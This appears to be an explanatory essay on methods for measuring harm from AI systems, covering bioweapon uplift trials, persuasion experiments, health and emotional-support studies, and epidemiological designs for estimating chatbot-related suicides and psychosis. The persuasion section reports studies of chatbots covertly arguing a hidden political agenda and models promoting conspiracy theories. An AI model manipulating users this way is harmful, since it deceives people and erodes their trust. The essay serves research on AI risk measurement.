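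Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all published safety frameworks that tie the release of a model to risk thresholds. For these weapons, according to Gupta and colleagues, the thresholds mostly concern whether a model would help non-experts reliably produce and deploy a weapon. To reach the threshold, the model must also provide expert-level instruction and make a material difference, which Gupta and colleagues interpret as a statistically significant difference that is large enough to matter.

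Uplift results can affect a model's release. Zhang, Knight and colleagues report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) that Anthropic found notable uplift on acquiring bioweapons in its own trials with novices, and that this contributed to a stricter safety designation for Claude Opus 4.

### Two trials with biology novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the largest public trial in a physical laboratory, found little or no uplift from language models. In summer 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked independently on a series of biosecurity-relevant tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). Zhang and colleagues instead gave novices biology problems to solve on a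 computer, and those with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than those without.

| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Hands-on laboratory tasks | Questions and problems on a computer |
| Participants | 153 novices | 57 novices |
| Control group | Internet, with AI tools blocked | Internet, with AI tools forbidden |
| Time | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks |
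| Safeguards | Safety classifiers off | Models' safeguards on |
| Main outcome | Completing the core tasks | Accuracy |
| Estimated effect (95% range) | 1.42 times the success rate on a typical task (0.74 to 2.62) | 4.16 times more accurate (2.63 to 6.87) |

These results are compatible, because answering a question about an experiment is different from carrying it out. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which suggests that people needed to see some things done. The trials also differed in other ways that affect what their results mean.

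Participants' skill matters because a beginner may not know what to ask or how to spot a wrong answer, while an expert may not need the help. Gupta and colleagues therefore set a minimum and a maximum level of education for participants in most of their domains. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models alone often did better than the novices who used them, so a more skilled user, or one who copied the model's answers, might have gained more. The estimate of 4.16 applies to these novices and may not hold for other people who might misuse a model.

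A developer should turn the safeguards off in a trial to learn what a model could contribute if someone bypassed them or stole its weights, and leave them on to learn what ordinary users can get. The distinction may have mattered little in Zhang and colleagues' study, since 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty obtaining sensitive information despite the safeguards.

The time limit can change the result in either direction. With more time, people may learn to use a model better, but the control group may also catch up. On one of the laboratory tasks, people with language models succeeded about six days sooner, and 68.8% of them eventually succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group. The difference in success rates was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.059).

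The laboratory trial's main weakness was its sample size. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the language-model group to complete the core tasks. So few people in either group did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The estimate of 1.42 comes from a later analysis that pooled the tasks, and its range includes both a reduction in success and a large increase.

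Zhang and colleagues had even fewer participants. Ten did many tasks each, alternating between working with and without language models, and the other 47 typically did one each. Alternating removes differences in ability between the groups. But someone who learns from a model on one task may also do better on the next one without it, which would make the uplift look smaller than it is.

A framework that counts only statistically significant uplift therefore gives developers an incentive to run small trials, which are less likely to detect it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends an even stricter threshold for new causal claims, a P value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. This would reduce false alarms but make it easier to miss a real danger. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot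 study, argues that such trials can't rely on significance tests and should combine the numbers with observations of what participants did. At a minimum, a developer should report the largest effect the data don't rule out. In the laboratory trial, this was about 2.6 times the success rate.

### How much does AI add to persuasion?

Persuasion is easier to study than biology because a trial can involve thousands of people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

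Compared with the control group, people who had talked to the persuasive AI moved about 13 points toward its position. Human persuaders moved people less:

| Human persuader | Effect compared with the control group | AI's lead over the human (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points (4.1 to 7.1) |
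| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points (4.3 to 7.5) |

How much the AI adds therefore depends on what it replaces. If a campaign uses it instead of canvassers, each conversation moves opinion about 6 points more than a canvasser would, but if nobody would otherwise have talked to these voters, the AI adds 13 points. AI might also let a campaign hold far more conversations, so *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compares the costs of chatbots and ordinary campaigning, and considers whether voters receive a message at all as well as whether they accept it.

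Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) used campaign advertisements as the baseline in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. They tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least, so a result for one model doesn't apply to AI in general.

Hackenburg and colleagues also investigated why the AI was more persuasive. When they limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. The unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12, and the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. This suggests the advantage comes largely from how much information the AI provides.

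In these conversations, the AI set out to persuade people who had agreed to discuss a topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied persuasion in a setting closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

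Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. The covert effect depends on both how persuasive the arguments were and how often people happened to bring up the topic, so its small size doesn't necessarily mean the arguments were weak. The combined effect is still the relevant one for estimating the harm from a chatbot with a hidden political agenda.

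Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This is convincing for assistants that people use mainly for other things, but less so for campaigns that contact voters to argue with them. Hackenburg and colleagues say such campaigns are reportedly already happening.

Changing someone's opinion also isn't necessarily harmful. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, measured an outcome closer to harm. They had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them, and the models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. Telling a model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost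 entirely refused to promote them. A trial that allows a model to lie can therefore give a very different estimate from one that tests the product with its safeguards on.

### Health advice and emotional support

For health advice, we also need to know what people would have done without the model. Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people written medical scenarios in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a trial cited in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026). Participants had to identify conditions that could explain the symptoms and decide what to do, such as seeing a doctor or calling an ambulance. Some had help from one of three language models, while a control group could use any source they liked.

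On their own, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may be better at getting the necessary details from users. But the gap shows why a developer can't treat a model's score on medical questions as a measure of how much it will help patients.

Bean and colleagues also had a language model play the patient, which is much cheaper than recruiting people, but the simulated conversations did not predict the failures with real users. Simulated patients may be useful for finding bad replies, but this result is a reason not to use them to estimate uplift. Simulated patients also can't be harmed, so they can't show what a bad reply does to someone.

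In trials of emotional support, effects may take weeks to appear. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, but every group had a chatbot. Heavier users tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Since participants chose how much to use it, lonelier people may have used it more. To measure what the chatbot added to loneliness, the trial would have needed a group without one.

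### Volunteers and rare harms

The people in these trials differ from those who cause or suffer the worst harms. A volunteer who plans an imaginary attack for pay has less reason to persist than a real attacker, and an adult who signs up for a chatbot study may be very different from a suicidal teenager. Researchers can reduce this difference by recruiting people with relevant skills or problems, but it would be unethical to assign suicidal people to a chatbot expected to make them worse. Hackenburg and colleagues found a significant AI advantage in 45 of 49 subgroups of participants, but everyone in those subgroups had chosen to take part.

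Severe outcomes are usually too rare for a trial to detect. If none of 3,000 participants suffers a serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000 (the upper end of a 95% range). Mengesha and colleagues estimate that 243 million Americans used chatbots each week in late 2025, and a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean serious harm to 243,000 of them. A trial would need roughly 235,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 1 to 2 serious harms per 10,000 people.

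Researchers therefore measure more common events that might lead to the harm. Hong and colleagues, for example, tracked how far people got with each laboratory task as well as whether they finished it. The language-model group had a higher completion rate at 21 of 22 steps. These measurements show more clearly where the models helped, but they are useful for estimating harm only if getting further makes a harmful result more likely.

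### Does success in a trial lead to harm?

A model may affect a proxy, which is an outcome measured in place of the harm, without affecting the harm itself. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) examines whether the conversations that change attitudes most also change behavior most. Hackenburg and colleagues cite it as evidence that effects on attitudes and behavior can be unrelated. They therefore ran a fourth experiment, in which participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence compared with a control conversation, and professional canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence.

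A donation of a few pence is real behavior, but far from voting differently or joining an extremist group. The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect on policy attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations.

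Some writers doubt that AI persuasion matters much outside experiments. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that turning this ability into real influence may be harder than showing it in a study. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, says there is no evidence of it in the real world, although every campaign has access to the technology. That is a reason to doubt very large effects, but it is weaker evidence against small ones, since a shift of a percentage point or two would be hard to distinguish from everything else that influences an election.

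Uplift trials for weapons also do not measure whether a model leads more people to attempt an attack, because the researchers tell every participant to try. Suppose ten people attempt an attack and each has a 5% chance of success, so the expected number of successful attacks is 0.5. If a model raises the chance to 7%, the expected number rises to 0.7. If the model also encourages ten more people to try, it rises to 1.4. A trial can measure the change from 5% to 7%, but not the effect of the extra attempts. It also does not measure how often the police would stop an attack. Gupta and colleagues had experts estimate this from the written plans, which makes the outcome more relevant but dependent on the experts' judgment.

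### Control groups that use AI, and results that age

People who work without AI are also increasingly hard to find. If some of the control group secretly use it, the trial will understate the uplift. Suppose 20% of people succeed without a model and 40% with one. If a quarter of the control group uses the model anyway, 25% of the control group will succeed, and the measured difference will shrink from 20 percentage points to 15. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the devices and network they provided. Four people in the control group still reported occasional AI use, but excluding them didn't change the conclusions.

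Blocking the control group from using AI lets a trial measure what AI adds altogether, but that group then resembles fewer and fewer people outside the trial. A company deciding whether to release a new model may care more about what it adds for people who already have an older one. A trial with three groups (no AI, the older model and the new model) could measure both, but it would need more participants.

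Uplift results also go out of date quickly. A RAND trial using models from summer 2023 found no significant difference in the quality of biological attack plans, but Gupta and colleagues note that it involved only 15 teams. Hong and colleagues tested much better models two years later, and newer ones came out before the trial ended. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the conversations from that trial and found that the models had made several consequential errors that 2026 models no longer make. The paper suggests that future trials could find greater uplift.

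An old trial can still set a rough lower limit on how much newer models help, if they are better at the same tasks and people use them in similar ways. Researchers can also put the original participants' questions to a new model, which costs much less than another eight weeks in a laboratory. But a better answer would have changed what participants asked and did next, so only a new trial can show how much the new model helps.

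## Can incident counts and experiments be combined into one estimate?

We can use an incident database to estimate how many people came to harm while using an AI. We can then estimate what share of that harm the AI added by comparing users with similar people who don't use it. Multiplying the two estimates gives the harm due to the AI, but only if both describe the same people and the same harm. For chatbots, both estimates are so uncertain that the result is a wide range.

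### From 500 recorded harms to an estimate

Suppose we want to know how many more avoidable hospital stays the users of a hypothetical health chatbot had last year than they would have had without it. A database lists 500 avoidable stays among these users.

Most harms never reach a database, so we divide the incident count by the share that does. That share is usually a guess. Open Forum's *AI chatbots and mental health* points out that there is no reliable estimate of how often AI-related harms occur, so we can't know what fraction of them people report. We will assume the share is between 10% and 50%.

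Next we need the relative risk (RR), which is the rate of harm among users divided by the rate among comparable non-users. We assume it is between 1.2 and 2. The excess fraction is then (RR − 1)/RR, the same quantity we calculated earlier from the rates of missed cancers.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded hospital stays | 500 | 500 |
| Share of stays that reach the database | 50% | 10% |
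| All avoidable stays among users | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Relative risk | 1.2 | 2 |
| Excess fraction | 17% | 50% |
| Stays the chatbot accounts for | about 170 | 2,500 |

Better information about the reporting rate would narrow this range more than better information about the relative risk, because uncertainty about reporting widens the range by a factor of 5 and uncertainty about the relative risk widens it by a factor of 3. If we learned that people report exactly 25% of cases, the range would shrink to between 333 and 1,000. If we instead learned that the relative risk was exactly 1.5, it would shrink to between 333 and 1,667.

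But whether the chatbot does harm on balance depends only on the relative risk, because the reporting rate can't change the sign of the estimate. If the relative risk were 0.9, the chatbot would have prevented about 560 stays in the high estimate instead of adding 2,500.

The first step can also go wrong because the relative risk applies to all avoidable stays among users, but people mostly report those in which somebody suspected the chatbot. The chatbot probably caused a larger share of these suspected cases than of the rest. If we correct only for unreported suspected cases and then apply the excess fraction for all users, the estimate will be too low.

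### Subtracting the harm that AI prevents

Whether we need to subtract averted harms depends on where the relative risk comes from. On the 100 scans the AI wrongly clears, the relative risk of a miss is 2, so the AI accounts for 30 of the 60 misses. Subtracting the 70 misses it prevents on the other 900 scans gives a net effect of 40 fewer misses than without the AI.

If we compare all 1,000 scans instead, the relative risk is 110/150, or 0.73, and the same formula gives 40 fewer misses. This figure already accounts for the 70, so subtracting them again would count them twice. The estimate for the health chatbot compares all its users with comparable non-users, so it already accounts for the hospital stays that good advice prevented.

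For chatbots, the evidence on averted harm comes mostly from users' own reports. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, 30 of whom (3%) said, without being asked specifically, that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. We should take these reports seriously, but they don't give us a number to subtract from a count of harms. Some of the students might have recovered or found other help without Replika, and people whom the app had made worse may have stopped using it before the survey. Halting suicidal thoughts is also not the same as preventing a death, so multiplying the 3% by the number of chatbot users would produce a meaningless total.

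### If users would have switched to another model

Many users of the health chatbot would ask another one if it were withdrawn. If 80% of all its users would get equally harmful advice from another model, withdrawing the chatbot would prevent only a fifth of the harm it accounts for, or about 33 to 500 hospital stays. This is the chatbot's marginal contribution compared with the models that would replace it.

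How harmful the replacement is matters as much as how many people switch:

Own contribution = harm compared with no AI × (1 − share who switch × harm the replacement adds, relative to this model)

If the replacement adds half as much harm as the chatbot, withdrawing the chatbot prevents 60% of the total, or 100 to 1,500 stays. Withdrawal prevents nothing if the replacement is 25% more harmful than the chatbot, and adds harm if the replacement is worse than that.

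These contributions can't be added across companies. Suppose three interchangeable chatbots each account for 1,000 hospital stays compared with no AI, and 80% of each one's users would switch to one of the others if it were withdrawn. Each company could truthfully say that its product adds only 200 stays. Those figures add up to 600, but withdrawing all three chatbots would prevent 3,000. The two merging fires present the same problem, since removing either one alone would not have saved the house. Comparing a chatbot with what its users would switch to is right for deciding whether to withdraw that one product, but a government considering a rule for all chatbots should compare them with no chatbot, or with chatbots that follow the rule.

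We know little about how many people would switch. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, many of its users campaigned to keep it, and *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) identifies alternatives and migration as one theme of their posts. But people who campaign to save a model are probably less willing to replace it than its other users, so we can't estimate from their posts what share of users would switch.

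### How many deaths would occur among users anyway?

Raw counts can mislead when a product has very many users. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. According to IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025), the global suicide rate was 8.9 per 100,000 in 2021, the latest year for which the World Health Organization (WHO) has published estimates. At a rate of about 9 per 100,000, we would expect roughly 108,000 suicides a year among 1.2 billion people even if ChatGPT had no effect.

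This figure is rough because ChatGPT's users differ from the world's population. The global rate includes young children, who very rarely die by suicide and are less likely to use ChatGPT. Rates also vary by country. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* gives a US rate of 14.2 per 100,000 for 2022, which would imply about 170,000 deaths if applied to all users. Under any of these assumptions, even thousands of documented deaths among users would not by themselves show that ChatGPT raised the risk.

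They would not show that it was safe either. If ChatGPT raised its users' risk by 1%, it would add about 1,080 deaths a year, and if it lowered the risk by 1%, it would prevent about as many. Either effect would matter a great deal, but it would change the world's total of 727,000 suicides by only about 0.15%. WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use* reports that only 86 of 183 member states have death records good enough to estimate suicide rates directly, so we could not detect such a small change in the world total.

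National trends have the same limitation. The Cato Institute (2026) opposes a bill that would ban young Americans from using chatbots, and argues that youth suicide would have risen along with chatbot use if chatbots were a meaningful cause. This is some evidence against a large effect. But the overall US suicide rate rose 5% between 2020 and 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT's release, so other causes can easily change the rate by more than a small chatbot effect would.

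Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent, which comes from *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). If that share still holds, it amounts to 1.8 million of 1.2 billion weekly users. It measures how many people in distress talk to ChatGPT, not how many it harms. About 5.2% of American adults report serious thoughts of suicide in a year, so we should expect many such conversations even if chatbots never cause these thoughts.

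The 0.15% is also hard to measure. If an automated detector wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 users who show no such signs, it would produce about 1.2 million false positives a week, two-thirds of the 1.8 million. OpenAI warns about false positives and says its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

### What observational studies have found

Without a trial, researchers have to find the relative risk by comparing people who chose to use AI with people who didn't. The simplest way is a survey at one point in time. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* covers 20,847 people, and the odds of at least moderate depression were 30% higher among those who used AI daily.

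Putting 1.3 into the formula would give an excess fraction of 23%, but this would be wrong for two reasons. The 1.3 is an odds ratio, which overstates relative risk when an outcome is common. If 20% of non-users were depressed, 30% higher odds would mean that 24.5% of daily users were depressed, which is a relative risk of about 1.23 and an excess fraction of 18%. More importantly, depressed people may turn to AI more often, in which case some or all of the 18% isn't due to AI.

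Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes*, addressed the second problem by following people over time. They used surveys from June 2024 to January 2025 to imitate a randomized trial, weighting the data to make frequent and infrequent AI users comparable at the start. Frequent users later scored 0.18 points lower on a 27-point depression scale, with a 95% range from 0.94 points lower to 0.59 higher. The study found no sign that AI use made people more depressed on average.

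This is better evidence than the single survey, but it can't rule out rare, severe harm. If AI made one user in 1,000 worse by 10 points, the average would rise by only 0.01 points. Only 16% of the original participants completed the follow-up, and those who became seriously ill may have been less likely to return. Perlis and colleagues say they cannot exclude harm to vulnerable people.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, found less reassuring results for Replika. They identified 3,451 Reddit users who wrote about "my Replika" or "my Rep" and compared their posts in the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika community. They did the same for three control groups: people who posted about chatbots such as ChatGPT, about voice assistants, or about neither. They matched users on earlier activity, language and signs of distress.

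The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the control group from the change among Replika users. If posts expressing loneliness rose from 2% to 3% among Replika users and from 2% to 2.4% among controls, the estimated effect would be 0.6 percentage points. Yuan and colleagues found increases in language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts, as well as in expressions of grief and focus on other people.

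The main doubt is whether the two groups would have changed in the same way without Replika. Someone might download a companion app just after a breakup and then write sadder posts because of the breakup. Matching on the previous year can't remove a difference that is only beginning to appear. The study also measures the language of Reddit posts rather than diagnoses. Some people had probably used Replika for months before they first posted about it.

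We can choose a baseline by choosing a control group. If the control group is people who posted about neither kind of AI, the estimate is closer to Replika's whole effect. If it is people who posted about ChatGPT and similar chatbots, the estimate is closer to Replika's effect beyond that of its alternatives. We therefore should not reduce this second estimate by another 80% for users who would have switched.

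Short randomized trials of AI companions with low-risk adults can be practical and ethical, though Yuan and colleagues argue that a randomized trial of such a personal technology would be neither. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games daily for 21 days. It found no overall difference in loneliness or social health. But three weeks is short, and people assigned to a companion may use it very differently from people who seek one out.

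### Releases and withdrawals

A new release changes the AI for many people at once, whether or not they want the change. If a company gives it to some users before others, and doesn't choose who gets it first by how distressed they are, the users still waiting can serve as a comparison group.

Researchers outside the company can usually see only the release date. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (Munira and Manikonda, 2026) linked 210,840 reviews of the Character AI app to the version available when each appeared. Ratings fluctuated between versions, and some releases drew especially negative reviews. But people choose whether to write a review, and a bad one may reflect anything from a crash to a stricter safety filter, so we can't turn the ratings into a relative risk.

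The dates of incidents also have to be compared with growth in chatbot use. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched records from December 2022 to April 2026 for 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. They found 28 patients whose psychosis had apparently worsened with chatbot use. Of the 28 interactions, 24 appeared in the records after GPT-4o was released in May 2024, a little before the middle of the period. This apparent steep rise came when many more people were using chatbots and doctors had probably become more likely to ask about them. Bergson and colleagues say that their study cannot establish causation.

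The same caution applies to *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), which analyzes 185 reports of harm. Most involved ChatGPT, possibly because it has the most users. The harms began mainly between April and September 2025. The paper recommends following people over time and relating harms to model releases and updates. The median person in these reports had used chatbots for 12 months, so a study of only the first few weeks after a release could miss much of the harm.

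If an AI causes harm, withdrawing it should reduce that harm. Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT let researchers study the effect of withdrawal, though on productivity rather than harm. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that the ban immediately lowered software developers' productivity in Italy by 8.7%, compared with developers elsewhere. Some people may have got around the ban with virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. This would have made the measured effect smaller, as secret AI use in a control group does.

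GPT-4o's withdrawal could allow a comparison that measures harm more directly. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default in August 2025, temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users after complaints, and ended developers' access to it in February 2026. A researcher with the right data could compare changes in hospital visits among paying users, who got GPT-4o back, with changes among other users.

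However, most users switched to GPT-5, so the comparison would be between GPT-4o and its successor rather than between GPT-4o and no chatbot. OpenAI was also changing its safeguards during the same months. Some users had relied on GPT-4o as a companion or in place of a therapist, and losing it may itself have distressed them. If they got worse after the withdrawal, that would not show that the model had been good for them.

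### Random assignment by the company

A company can avoid most of these problems by randomly deciding which users get a new safeguard first. It would also have enough users to study very rare harms. A trial would need about 4.8 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in annual deaths from 9 to 10.8 per 100,000 (a relative risk of 1.2). No university could recruit that many people, but each group would be only 0.4% of 1.2 billion users.

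OpenAI has compared ChatGPT's replies with and without "safety summaries", which are meant to help it recognize risks that become clear only over time. OpenAI reports that users had no meaningful preference between the two in everyday chats. This helps check that the safeguard doesn't spoil ordinary conversations, but it doesn't measure how much harm the safeguard prevents. To measure that, OpenAI would have to find out what happened to people afterwards.

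Such a trial would compare a chatbot with a safeguard to the same chatbot without it. The version with the safeguard is close to the baseline in the design claims against OpenAI. The trial would give the relative risk of leaving out the safeguard, but not of using a chatbot at all. It would be unethical for a company to withhold a safeguard that it has good reason to believe prevents serious harm, but if it has to release the safeguard gradually anyway, it could randomize who gets it first.

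If the company can't randomly assign who uses a feature, it can randomly assign who is offered it. Suppose it offers a companion feature to a random half of its users, a quarter of those offered it turn it on, and the rate of harm is 1 per 10,000 higher in that half than in the other. If the offer affects only people who accept it, the feature raised their rate of harm by 4 per 10,000.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026) uses this reasoning in a field experiment with customer service workers at Alibaba, some of whom had access to an AI assistant but never used it. The researchers checked the assumption by looking at these workers and found that access had no significant effects on them.

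### Starting from the people who were harmed

Researchers can often study a rare harm more efficiently with a case-control study, which compares the earlier AI use of people who suffered the harm with that of similar people who did not. Suppose 100 of 200 patients with a first psychotic episode had used a chatbot heavily in the previous month, compared with 80 of 200 people of the same age from the same area. The odds of heavy use are 100/100 among the patients and 80/120 among the others, so the odds ratio is 1.5. For a rare harm, this is close to the relative risk, so the excess fraction among heavy users would be about a third.

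The Vanderbilt study is a useful start, but it isn't a case-control study because its comparison groups also consisted of patients with psychotic disorders whose records mentioned AI. It therefore can't show how common chatbot use is among similar people without psychosis. Even a case-control study would have to account for the possibility that early psychosis makes people use chatbots more.

A case-crossover study compares each person with themselves at another time. Donald Redelmeier and Robert Tibshirani used this design in 1997 to compare drivers' phone calls just before a crash with their calls at the same time on an earlier day. They estimated that the risk of a crash was about four times as high when a driver was using a mobile phone.

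For a chatbot, researchers could check whether each person had a very long session on the day before their crisis, and whether they had one on the same weekday a week earlier. Suppose 60 people had one only on the day before the crisis, and 40 had one only on the earlier day. The estimated relative risk is 60 divided by 40, or 1.5. People who had a long session on both days or on neither don't affect the result.

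This design controls for factors that stay constant, such as a person's age or history of illness, but not for a sudden event, such as losing a job, that leads to both the long session and the crisis. It also works poorly for studying dependence that builds up over a year, because the person would have been using the chatbot on both days. It suits driver assistance better, because a driver switches the system on and off and a crash happens at a definite moment. Researchers could compare whether the system was on at the time of the crash with whether it was on when the same driver last used that road, as long as conditions such as traffic and weather were similar.

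### Who has the data?

A study of rare, severe harm generally needs both the AI company's or carmaker's records of who used its product and when, and hospital, death registry and police records of who came to harm.

| Design | Needed from the AI company or carmaker | Needed from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Staggered release | Which version each user had, and on what dates | Dates of hospital visits, crashes or deaths |
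| Withdrawal | Who used the old model, and what they used afterwards | The same dates, before and after the withdrawal |
| Random assignment | Which group each user was in, including those who stopped using the product | The same outcomes for both groups |
| Case-control | Earlier use by people with and without the harm | Diagnoses, and a list of comparable people |
| Case-crossover | The time of each session or trip | The exact time of the harm |

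None of these designs necessarily requires anyone to read private conversations. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes how OpenAI ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million conversations without human review. In the accompanying four-week trial, Fang and colleagues also compared the content of 31,857 conversations with participants' reports of their own wellbeing. So a company can connect logs with outcomes when users agree to take part.

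Linking logs to medical or death records is harder because an account may contain only an email address, while a death certificate has a name and date of birth. A public health agency could receive coded identifiers from the AI company and the record holders, match them, and publish only totals. Researchers could also ask hospital patients to share their chat histories, which wouldn't require the company's cooperation, but patients who agreed might differ from those who refused.

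The death records would still be incomplete, because officials record some suicides as accidents or as deaths of undetermined intent. This doesn't bias the relative risk if the records miss the same share of suicides among users and non-users. Suppose 120 users and 100 non-users die by suicide, in groups of equal size, and the records miss a quarter of the deaths in each group. The recorded numbers are then 90 and 75, and the relative risk is still 1.2. But the recorded excess is 15 deaths instead of 20, so we would have to correct that count.
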